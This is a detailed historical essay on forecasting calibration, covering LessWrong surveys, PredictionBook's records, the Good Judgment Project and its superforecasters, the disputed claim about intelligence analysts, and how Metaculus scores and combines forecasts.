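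The 2014 survey was a better test because it had ten questions. Respondents were still overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. They gave themselves an average 35% chance of naming the densest planet, and 18% got it right, while on the name of a Norse god they gave themselves 75% and 87% were right. A reader added up the answers of 1,141 people and found that on average they expected to get 4.79 of the ten right and got 4.40, a gap of about four percentage points. When a respondent's confidence rose by ten points, the chance of being right rose by about nine.

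People closer to the community were slightly better calibrated. The 127 respondents with at least 1,000 karma, the points members earn from one another's votes, expected 4.98 right answers and got 4.83. The 91 who had attended a CFAR workshop were also overconfident by only 0.15 of a question. But so were the 260 respondents with the highest test scores, and across the whole sample overconfidence correlated only weakly with ties to the community (−0.085). The gaps are small enough that one question could account for them, since removing the item about the best-selling video game would have left the high-karma group almost exactly calibrated.

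By 2014, LessWrong readers seem to have been only mildly overconfident on trivia, though this may partly reflect who chose to read the site and answer the survey. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, gave its own readers a calibration test and found that the average reader was overconfident. The two groups answered different questions, so these results can't show whether either had better calibration habits.

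### What the forecast records show

Unlike trivia scores, PredictionBook's records show how people do on events that haven't happened yet. The site publishes every individual forecast, and by 2021 it had 13 years of them. A volunteer researcher extracted 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions. Most users made fewer than five predictions: 615 made one and 545 made two to four. The 76 users who each made more than 100 predictions supplied 68% of the total.

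The table groups users by how many predictions they made. It uses the one-sided Brier score, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The overconfidence figure is the fraction of the distance to 50% that a group's forecasts should have moved to minimise its Brier score.

| Predictions per user | Users | Brier score | Overconfidence | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 48% | 0.220 |
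| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 39% | 0.209 |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31% | 0.199 |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22% | 0.184 |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11% | 0.165 |
| More than 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 6% | 0.152 |

One-time users did barely better than a coin flip. Correcting for their overconfidence would have meant lowering a 90% forecast to about 71%, compared with 88% for the heaviest users. Among people who made fewer than five predictions, events given a probability of 80% to 90% happened only 50% to 60% of the time. All the groups made forecasts about equally far from 50%, so the newcomers were not compensating for knowing less by being more cautious.

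The last column shows that correcting the newcomers' overconfidence improves their score from 0.245 to 0.220, still far behind the regulars' 0.153. Most of the difference lay in discrimination, or in the questions each group chose, and calibration exercises improve neither. The regulars may also look better partly because people with discouraging results left.

Surprisingly, the longest-range predictions had the best Brier scores and were the least overconfident. The score was 0.162 both for the roughly 36,000 predictions made less than a year ahead and for the 7,081 made one to three years ahead. It was 0.149 for the 2,850 made three to five years ahead and 0.140 for the 1,369 made further ahead. The most likely explanation is that people asked different questions about the distant future, many of them easier. Forecasts on any single question tend to improve as its date approaches, but a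 comparison across questions can hide this.

The clearer problem was that events happened less often than users expected, especially at longer horizons. Every group of users, including heavy users, had this bias. The researcher fitted a straight line relating stated probabilities to outcomes for half of the forecasters with at least 25 predictions. The line corrected a stated 70% to 64% for forecasts under a year and to 49% for forecasts of more than five years. These corrections are rough. The long-range line turns a stated 10% into a probability below zero, and the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated for the other half of the forecasters.

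The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Most asked whether a particular thing would happen, and a plausible story makes such a thing seem more likely than it is. The answer was yes for only about 41% of the questions that lighter users forecast on. PredictionBook's own graph understated this error because it pooled 30% forecasts with 70% forecasts, which partly cancels it out.

The Metaculus dataset was smaller, with 798 settled yes-or-no questions and, for each, the crowd's median forecast at up to 101 points in time, weighted towards recent forecasts. The crowd was underconfident overall, as one would expect if individual errors partly cancel. Its Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year ahead and about 0.17 for longer ones. The short-range forecasts were very well calibrated. At longer range, events again happened less often than predicted, although the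 most confident long-range forecasts came from very few questions. The groups are also not independent, because the same question could appear in several of them as the crowd's forecast changed.

The bias matters for AI forecasts, which are often about whether a system will reach some milestone by a given year. But the PredictionBook records are mostly about other subjects, and a general tendency can't show whether a particular field is moving faster than people expect, so the bias alone may not justify lowering AI forecasts. PredictionBook also hosted predictions about AI, including general AI by 2018 and by 2030, and some extended about 100 years ahead. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that these predictions all depend on one another and that almost none had come due, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the whole subject without knowing it.

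### Whether practice helps

To see whether people improve, the researcher compared the first 50 and last 50 predictions of users who had made more than 100. Their Brier score went from 0.153 to 0.156, and their overconfidence from 7.0% to 7.9%. Neither improved, but the later questions may have been harder. PredictionBook users as a whole scored 0.147 on the questions in the first batch, better than these regular users, and 0.156 on those in the last batch, the same as the regulars. The regulars had caught up, which is weak evidence of learning.

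A second comparison was just as inconclusive. Among users with at least 50 predictions, the score improved from 0.159 on the first ten to 0.153 on the next forty, but the score for all users on those same questions improved by half as much. Making several comparisons also makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance. Some of these users had surely practised elsewhere before, and many of their early predictions were still unsettled when they made their last, so they couldn't have learned from those outcomes. Revising forecasts wasn't associated with better scores either, though three people made about half of all the revisions.

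Experience without a scoring system may make calibration worse. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found that older people were more certain that they knew the truth, and suggested that a lifetime of experience raises confidence without improving calibration. The pattern was strongest when people stated probabilities and disappeared when they gave ranges.

Training with immediate feedback has a better record. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions with stated probabilities and discussed their results after every 200. Most began poorly calibrated, and all of those improved substantially. Nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback, about two hours in, though the training ran for eleven sessions. George Benson and Dilek Önkal found gains of similar size when people practised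 on a forecasting task. Alpert and Raiffa's students improved less. Their ranges had been far too narrow, and after one round of feedback 23% of the true answers still fell outside them.

These experiments mainly show that people get better at the exercise they are doing. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that the skill transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This limited transfer is the best reason to doubt that an hour with the credence game will make someone a calibrated forecaster of politics or AI.

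The evidence from workplaces is more encouraging but less rigorous. In 1997 the consultant Douglas Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, which sold research on the computer industry, and asked them to judge 20 predictions that would settle by June, such as whether Intel would release its 300 MHz Pentium. The analysts came out very close to calibrated, while 16 executives among Giga's clients, who had no training, were very overconfident on the same list. But Hubbard, who sells such training, did not assign people to it at random, and the analysts forecast for a living, so they may have been better from the start. Geologists at the oil company Shell had given a 40% chance to sites that produced oil less than 20% of the time. They became well calibrated after working through old cases from the company's files, but they had practised on oil sites rather than trivia. The main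 randomised test on real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose training covered much more than calibration.

The design of the exercises also gives reason to expect that the skill will transfer only partly to forecasting. In a two-answer quiz, neither answer stands for an event happening, so players can't learn that plausible events usually don't happen. They also get no practice in looking up how often similar things have happened, or in changing their minds as news comes in. Quizzes do teach players what 90% confidence should feel like, and the records suggest that newcomers need to learn this.

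Quantified Intuitions added a second app, Pastcasting, to try to close this gap. It gives users real forecasting questions that have already settled, along with older search results, and scores their answers immediately. It works only when the user doesn't remember the outcome, so people who follow AI closely will find few AI questions to practise on.

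## The Good Judgment Project and its LessWrong volunteers, 2011 to 2015

PredictionBook's users picked their own questions and had no control group, so their records couldn't settle whether practice helps. From September 2011, the psychologists who ran the Good Judgment Project collected better evidence by giving thousands of volunteers the same questions about world politics and randomly choosing who got training and who worked in a team. Some of the volunteers came from LessWrong.

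### The tournament

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams that competed in a forecasting programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid the teams. According to Tetlock and colleagues, each team could recruit forecasters, question them and combine their answers however it liked. Each team submitted a probability for every open question every day.

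The intelligence agencies chose the questions, about 100 a year. Typical subjects were the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012. The average question stayed open for 102 days. A participant told Kokotajlo that the organisers kept to questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90% (*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a 2019 review for the research group AI Impacts).

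Forecasters were graded by the two-sided Brier score, on which lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.50. The score was averaged over every day a question was open. Suppose a question asks whether a president will lose power within 100 days, and he doesn't. A forecaster who says 40% on the first day and never updates scores 0.32, while one who starts at 40% and lowers the figure evenly to zero scores about 0.11. Many volunteers didn't realise at first that every day counted. A LessWrong member who took part blamed poor early scores on people who treated forecasting as "fire and forget".

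IARPA averaged the forecasts of a control group and asked the teams to achieve a Brier score 20% lower than that average's in the first year and 50% lower by the fourth. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that Good Judgment beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. *The Superforecasters*, a feature in Luckbox magazine, reports that IARPA then stopped funding the other university teams and funded only Good Judgment until 2015.

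### Training, teams and the top 2%

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment team and ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. Recruits needed a university degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had postgraduate training. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

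The first year began with 2,246 people. Some got no training. Others took a 45-minute online module in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. A third group took a module on scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and check that the chances of rival outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. The researchers also had some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but see other people's forecasts, some work in teams of up to 25 who shared news and arguments on a website, and some trade in a prediction market.

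For the second year, the Good Judgment Project's researchers kept probability training, solo forecasting, teams and prediction markets. They also put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12. They called these people superforecasters.

The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
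|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut the error by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. The benefit of training was less clear at the start and end of a question, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Still, it is surprising that such a short module had an effect that lasted eight months. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years, reports a gain from training of 6% to 11%.

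Part of the benefit could have come from effort, since people who have taken a course may try harder. Mellers and colleagues checked whether trained forecasters and team members did better only because they forecast later or updated more often. The effects remained after they controlled for both.

The superforecasters' error scores were about half those of untrained people working alone, and they showed no sign of slipping back towards the average, as lucky winners would. But their lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers selected them for past accuracy, gave them a prestigious title, and put them in teams with other keen forecasters, all at once. Nobody put a comparable group of top scorers back into ordinary teams, so the data don't show how much of the lead came from existing ability and how much from the elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask how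 well the same people would have done without the label.

Much of the difference may come from effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answered 95 questions a year, compared with 61. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

The project's forecasters were well calibrated as a group. They made their worst errors when they claimed certainty early. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Training improved calibration, and superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of regular teams. Yet Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to discrimination, which they call resolution. Discrimination may also have set PredictionBook's heaviest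 users apart from newcomers.

Good methods did not guarantee a good score. One question in 2011 was whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such things happened in a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

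### How much came from the arithmetic

Good Judgment's biggest single gain came from better statistical methods for combining forecasts, which had little to do with anyone's habits of thought. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that these methods gave a 35% gain over a simple average, while better recruits, training, and more engaging ways of working each gave about 10%.

The methods gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremising. The reason for it is that people often hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each say 70% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be surer than 70%. A common formula takes the average forecast $p$ and a constant $a$ fitted to past questions:

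$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 2$, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. If the event happens, the two-sided Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.05. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.43. The change therefore improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

That was true in the tournament but may not be true elsewhere, for instance when the members of a crowd have all read the same three articles. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data suggested the method's success had been a fluke. The method should usually produce small gains and occasionally a large loss, so it could go a few lucky years without a large loss.

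LessWrong's rationalist tradition was mostly about one person holding well-calibrated beliefs. The tournament's evidence indicates that people forecast better when they keep score, and that using a decent formula to combine the forecasts of a few hundred such people improves accuracy much further.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

No published study shows that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts could read secret material, although this is the most famous claim about the project.

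The figure first appeared in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote, citing a participant, that the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts. A similar claim aired on radio the next year, and Campbell (2015), who took part in the fourth season, repeated it in an actuaries' newsletter.

Later writers usually cite a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and three colleagues. It can't have been Ignatius's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both from the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the paper's 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

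Goldstein's group compared Good Judgment with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded on some of the same questions. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% lower (lower is better). That method combined forecasts from everyone who stated probabilities, including thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and test results, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The data don't include a comparison between superforecasters alone and the analysts.

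*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), written for the consultancy Arb Research, is the most careful public examination of the result. They found that Good Judgment's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of Good Judgment's forecasts did notably worse. This suggests that some of the 34.7% gap came from comparing a clever formula for combining forecasts with a thinly traded market.

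How much is unknown, because no published work has run the analysts' individual probabilities through the same formula. Tim Oliver, a commenter on the review, objected that other explanations remained open. Good Judgment paid its volunteers a little, and analysts may trust information too much because it is secret. The scoring may also have favored Good Judgment's survey forecasters, who competed on the same daily Brier average that Goldstein's group used for the comparison, while the traders in both markets earned their points under a different rule.

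Tetlock may have unintentionally helped merge the two figures. In a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, he said the project had beaten the analysts' market "by 25 or 30 percent", and that superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin. A listener could easily confuse these two comparisons. The project's researchers then made the same mistake in print. In 2017 Mellers and others cited Goldstein's group as having found that superforecasters outperformed analysts by roughly 30%. Karvetski (2021), in the company's white paper *Superforecasters*, also credited the superforecasters themselves with an edge of over 30%. After the Arb review, the company confirmed that the 2013–14 data had no superforecaster-only pool and corrected its website.

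It is also unclear what the analysts' market represented, because analysts are specialists but chose which questions to trade on. Someone trading on the price of the rouble might have been an expert on the Horn of Africa. Researchers dispute whether the market was even as good as the agencies' ordinary written reports, let alone better. Stastny and Lehner (2018) concluded that it was better, based on probabilities that five analysts inferred from the reports. Mandel (2019) replied in a commentary whose title begins *Too soon to tell*. The five had first made their own forecasts, and the accuracy of those almost perfectly matched the accuracy of the probabilities they inferred, so the inferred probabilities may have reflected their own views rather than the reports.

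The remaining result is still impressive. When combined well, forecasts from a few thousand part-time volunteers without access to classified information were about a third more accurate than a market of professionals who had it. Superforecasters alone would probably have done about as well, since the next year there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a market of superforecasters and the formula that combined all the volunteers' forecasts. But in the popular version, the finding is about gifted individuals rather than about combining forecasts, which makes a better story but is less useful to anyone who wants to copy the result.

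### Volunteers from LessWrong

In August 2011 a member called XFrequentist posted the project's call for volunteers on LessWrong. In it, the project complained that people make forecasts all the time but "virtually never keep score", and offered recruits the chance to discover their "forecasting batting average". XFrequentist wrote below it, "Could that be any more LessWrong-esque?"

The Good Judgment Project suited LessWrong readers, but its methods didn't come from LessWrong. Its training drew on decades of psychology, including the calibration experiments of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, and Tetlock had been scoring experts' forecasts since the 1980s. Readers of the blogs saw something they already admired in the advertisement. The project also offered a steady supply of questions, an outside judge and other people to compete against, which PredictionBook had not.

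A few members reported in the comments of *[LINK] Get paid to train your rationality* that the project had accepted them. One thought the forecasting site looked rather like PredictionBook. This member answered every open question on the first night, then copied the answers into PredictionBook so they would not be "trapped" on the project's site.

Members also compared scores. One led a leaderboard with a Brier score of 0.18 until someone else reached 0.16. Another, at 0.19, found that a friend's leaderboard had different names and suspected that the organisers were inventing the rankings as part of the experiment. Mellers and colleagues say that each experimental group had its own leaderboard, so the two friends were most likely in different groups. Two others discovered that only one of them had received a calibration test after training. They started to work out who was in which arm of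 the study, until one of them asked to drop the subject.

Follow-up posts appeared in the next two years. In April 2012 a member ranked 28th of 203 in one experimental group announced that places were open for the second season, and mentioned that the tournament was a good source of predictions for PredictionBook. Another, who had finished first in a different group, posted a new call for volunteers in May and said they would regress towards the mean. Both members had done well and chose to report it, so their results don't show how LessWrong's volunteers did on average.

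Some members moved to DAGGRE, a rival among the five IARPA teams. Robin Hanson was one of its leaders, and it collected forecasts through a prediction market. One member who switched from Good Judgment was pleased with the decision. DAGGRE had paid the promised fee and covered participants' travel to a forecasting workshop.

Hanson's ideas were also at work well beyond his own team. The analysts' market and Good Judgment's market both used a pricing rule that he had devised, the logarithmic market scoring rule. In a small market a trader may find nobody to trade with. Under Hanson's rule a computer always takes the other side, and anyone may move the price. Apart from a scaling factor, a trader who moves the price from $p$ to $q$ ends up with

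$$\ln\frac{q}{p} \text{ if the event happens, and } \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \text{ if it does not.}$$

A trader who moves a price from 30% to 60% earns 0.69 if the event happens and loses 0.56 if it doesn't. This profit or loss equals the change in log score from the old price to the new one, so traders expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe. The scoring rule is the clearest case in this episode of a method passing from someone in the blogs' circle into official forecasting, but it came from Hanson's work as an economist, and LessWrong had no part in it.

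By December 2013 some of the enthusiasm had gone. Under *[Link] Good Judgment Project, Season Three*, one member said the questions had put them off, giving the mock example of whether a sack of rice would fall over when the Ethiopian delegation visited Ecuador in March, and that answering them didn't seem to help with calibration. Two others had also quit, and one of them recommended SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology. People who had come to forecasting through an interest in AI or science had little reason to care about most of the intelligence agencies' questions.

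Nobody seems to have counted how many of the project's forecasters, or its superforecasters, came from LessWrong. Mellers and colleagues list "science blogs" among their recruiting channels, along with professional societies and alumni associations, but give no breakdown. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also carried the call. The project had more than 2,000 participants in its first year and, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), over 25,000 by the end. A few dozen keen rationalists would have made little difference to the results, and the tournament probably influenced them more than they influenced it.

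### What the project handed on

Between 2010 and 2020, the intelligence agencies sponsored both the analysts' market and the methods from the tournament, but they struggled to work crowd forecasts into their regular analysis (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

The project also had successors outside government. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts, runs GJ Open, and owns the trademark "superforecaster", which was originally a rank in the experiment. Some superforecasters later joined Samotsvety, a small team that took up AI questions, and Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute.

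The project's most direct link to AI forecasting is Kokotajlo's review. In 2019 he went through the project's papers, Tetlock's books and an interview with a superforecaster to see what they implied for the work of AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. He later became one of the best-known AI forecasters.

His main lesson was to use the "outside view" far more than comes naturally, starting from how often similar things have happened and only then adjusting for the details of the case. The project had asked trained volunteers to tag the principles behind their forecasts, and using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores. Kokotajlo cautioned that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier.

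He also took from Tetlock the advice to break a hard question into parts, estimate each one, seek out people who disagree, and average over several models. A track record is the best guide to whom to believe, since a forecaster's accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. His own example of why numbers help came from answering Metaculus questions about the chance of human extinction from various causes. He saw that his probabilities were heading for a total above 100% and had to lower them all. Without numbers, he would have believed each scenario a little too much.

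Kokotajlo acknowledged that the research doesn't directly show whether these findings apply to AI forecasting. The project's questions ran for months, while the ones AI Impacts cared about might take decades to resolve. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and Tetlock has written that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond obvious predictions.

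Kokotajlo replied that the good practices look like general ways of finding the truth. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. This is reasonable evidence about differences between people, but weaker evidence about longer-range forecasting, because even the long questions in that comparison closed within about a year.

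The weekly scores are a further reason for doubt. Untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 in a question's first week to 0.26 in its last, and superforecasters from 0.25 to 0.07. A good part of everyone's accuracy came from following the news as the deadline approached. Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2045 won't have that kind of news for years.

The outside view is harder to apply to AGI than to a coup or an election, for which forecasters have a list of previous cases. They can compare AGI to the industrial revolution, or use earlier predictions by AI researchers or the growth of computing power, and each leads to a different answer. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own comparison is the proper outside view. He concluded that forecasters have to reason about causes in such cases. Kokotajlo accepted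 that the outside view might be useless for some questions about advanced AI, but noted that people constantly say this about geopolitics and are usually wrong.

The superforecaster he interviewed instead distinguished between continuing trends, such as the falling price of computing hardware, which seemed fairly easy to predict, and the appearance of new technologies, which seemed very hard to predict. AI timelines involve both, so a forecaster can be quite good at predicting one and have no tested skill at predicting the other.

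Tetlock suggested replacing a distant, vague question with a cluster of nearer, precise ones whose answers would be evidence about it. Forecasters can be scored on next year's benchmark results or chip spending even when they can't be scored on AGI. Tetlock had not yet tested the idea when Kokotajlo wrote, and its hardest step, deciding how much the near answers should change the forecast for the distant question, still relies on unscored judgment.

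## Metaculus from 2015: its founders, its scoring and its users

The intelligence agencies' tournament ended in 2015. That November, three scientists launched Metaculus, a public site for forecasting developments in science and technology. Some LessWrong volunteers at the Good Judgment Project had wanted questions on these subjects.

Metaculus's three founders were Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, both physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Max Wainwright, a data scientist. According to the site's FAQ, Laughlin was an expert in predictions ranging from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the very long-term stability of the solar system. The name Metaculus comes from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

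### Why two physicists wanted forecasts

Aguirre explained his reasons to the physics blogger Bee (2016) three months after the launch. He had recently helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with how AI, genetic engineering and other powerful technologies will develop. The institute could have hired researchers to forecast this, but Aguirre preferred to build a site that would gather predictions from many people, record who predicted well and combine their answers.

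His second reason came from physics. In 2006 he and the physicist Max Tegmark had started the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports risky research that government agencies tend to neglect, and he had long wondered how to judge such proposals. He thought, for example, that the search for signs that our universe once collided with another deserved a few years of a graduate student's time, but not a satellite. He hoped scientists' forecasts could help with decisions as small as which of 40 papers to read and as large as whether to spend $2 million on an experiment.

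This is close to what Hanson wanted in 1990, with a public record of accuracy in place of winnings. But Aguirre mentioned neither Hanson nor LessWrong in this interview or in a later one with Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast. The founders were academics with their own reasons to want forecasts, so the site originated mostly outside the rationalist community. The founders and the rationalists both worried about AI, however. Aguirre told Filan that his institute funded the first technical AI safety grants in 2015, and it also brought academics, nonprofits and AI companies together at conferences.

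When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to the institute, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little". He said that once people have defined a question carefully, hardly any decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%. Friedman's team had shown that fine distinctions make forecasts more accurate, but in Aguirre's view few decisions use the extra accuracy. He found more value in writing the questions, because this forced people to work out what they needed to know. He made an exception for larger differences, such as between 1% and 10%, and he believed that some people had left Ukraine because Metaculus put the chance of war higher than most commentators did. He also thought that people in AI safety took Metaculus's dates for AGI seriously.

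### From a proposal to a settled question

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators choose the best proposals and edit them for clarity. The staff avoid changing a question's terms once it opens, because a change could hurt people who have already forecast. The FAQ rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and suggests asking what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Questions may not ask when a particular person will die, or give anyone a reason to commit a crime. The staff give priority to science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health and geopolitics.

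The early site accepted only yes-or-no questions and probabilities from 1% to 99%. Users can now give probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% and also forecast numbers and dates. For these, a user moves sliders to shape a curve showing how likely each value is, and can combine up to five curves if there are several distinct possibilities. Some questions let users put probability outside the range shown. One such question, on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, resolved as "after 29 March 2022" because the range ended on that date and the booster had not flown.

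Users can also forecast pairs of conditional questions, such as how likely rain is tomorrow if it rains today and if it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. Aguirre listed such questions among his plans in 2016.

Only Metaculus administrators can settle a question, and they follow its written criteria rather than its background text. If nobody can establish what happened, they mark the question ambiguous. Since April 2023 they have also been able to annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. In either case nobody gets a score. "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" failed because it did not define ignition, and researchers define it in different ways. Questions about AGI could fail for the same reason.

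Another kind of faulty question can only settle as "yes" or not at all. One asked whether any prediction market would cost its users at least $1 million. A big loss would make the news, but proving that none had happened would take an impractical amount of research. If the administrators settled such questions when the answer was "yes" and annulled them otherwise, experienced users would learn to always forecast "yes", since doing so could only help their scores. Metaculus therefore says that it should annul such a question even if the event happens.

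### How the site scores a forecast

Until November 2023, Metaculus awarded points both for doing better than chance and for doing better than other users. It now measures these separately, with a Baseline score and a Peer score. Both are versions of the logarithmic score, and higher is better.

For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score uses the same formula as CFAR's credence game, so a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Anyone who rescales a logarithmic score so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the correct answer earns 100 will arrive at this formula, so the match is not evidence that Metaculus borrowed it from the rationalists.

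The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question:

$$100 \times (\ln p - \text{average of } \ln p \text{ for the other forecasters}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster can't change the second term, so subtracting it keeps the score proper. The scores on a question always add up to zero.

The FAQ gives an example of how this works over time. A question is open for five days and settles as "yes". Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day and says 20%. On the second day, the logarithms of their probabilities are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.61. The average for Bailey and Cedar is −1.06, so Alex is ahead by 0.84 and earns 84 points for that day. The site averages these daily scores over the life of the question and counts days without a forecast as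 zero.

| | Day 1 | Days 2 and 3, each | Days 4 and 5, each | Final Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex (80%) | +29 | +84 | +139 | +95 |
| Bailey (60%, then withdraws) | −29 | +41 | 0 | +10 |
| Cedar (20% from day 2) | 0 | −124 | −139 | −105 |

(The FAQ adds up rounded daily figures and gets 96, 10 and −106.)

Alex's forecast never changed, but it scored nearly five times as many points on the fourth day as on the first, because only Cedar was left to compare it with. A Peer score therefore depends partly on who else answered. The effect is smaller with the 80 or 90 forecasters on a typical question than with three, but it still makes Peer scores from two contests with different entrants hard to compare.

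Users could do fairly well by copying the crowd, so the site hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens, and in many tournaments keeps it hidden for a significant period. Tournament prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, so someone with twice a rival's total gets four times the money.

### How the site combines forecasts

In 2016 the site's community forecast was a plain median. In Alex's example, the median would be 70% on the first day, 60% once Cedar joined and 50% after Bailey left. Metaculus now takes each user's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones, so the community forecast can change with the news before everyone has updated their forecast.

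Metaculus also drops stale forecasts, which were a problem among Good Judgment's volunteers. By default a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. On a 30-year question, though, that is three years, so a forecast can stay in the median long after the user has stopped thinking about it.

In June 2017 the site added a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction. Its model adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and gave users different weights, much as Good Judgment had done. It was only slightly more accurate on average. On questions that settled in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community forecast. Metaculus stopped supporting it in November 2024.

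The advantage is larger on early forecasts than on average. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an independent analysis of the site's record as of March 2023, compares the two figures at different times before a question settled. The table gives one-sided Brier scores.

| Time before settlement | Questions | Community median | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
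| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

A year ahead, the model's error was 23% lower than the median's. One possible reason is that news brings everyone's forecasts together as the deadline approaches, so it matters less whose forecast counts most. But the rows cover different questions, so they don't show how accuracy changes over the life of a single question.

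### The record as a whole

Averaged over the whole time each question was open, the community's Brier score was 0.126 and the Metaculus Prediction's was 0.120. The site's track-record page showed a better score by default because it scored the community's last forecast before the answer was known. A reader who used the default got 0.092 for what he thought was the same set of questions. The default is reasonable for judging the final forecast, but people mostly consult forecasts earlier.

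The older set of 798 questions is more informative about calibration. The crowd was well calibrated within a year of settlement and less so beyond that.

The analysis also tested whether the crowd revised its forecasts sensibly. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in her probability should on average add up to the fall in her uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$. If she moves once from 50% to 80%, her squared change is 0.09, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If she goes up to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again, her movement is 0.27 for the same fall, and if she does this often she is probably overreacting to news. In the second half of each question's life, the Metaculus crowd's movement averaged 0.024 and its fall in uncertainty 0.019. The gap was not statistically significant, but the analysis tested each question separately, and a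 single question's history can provide little evidence.

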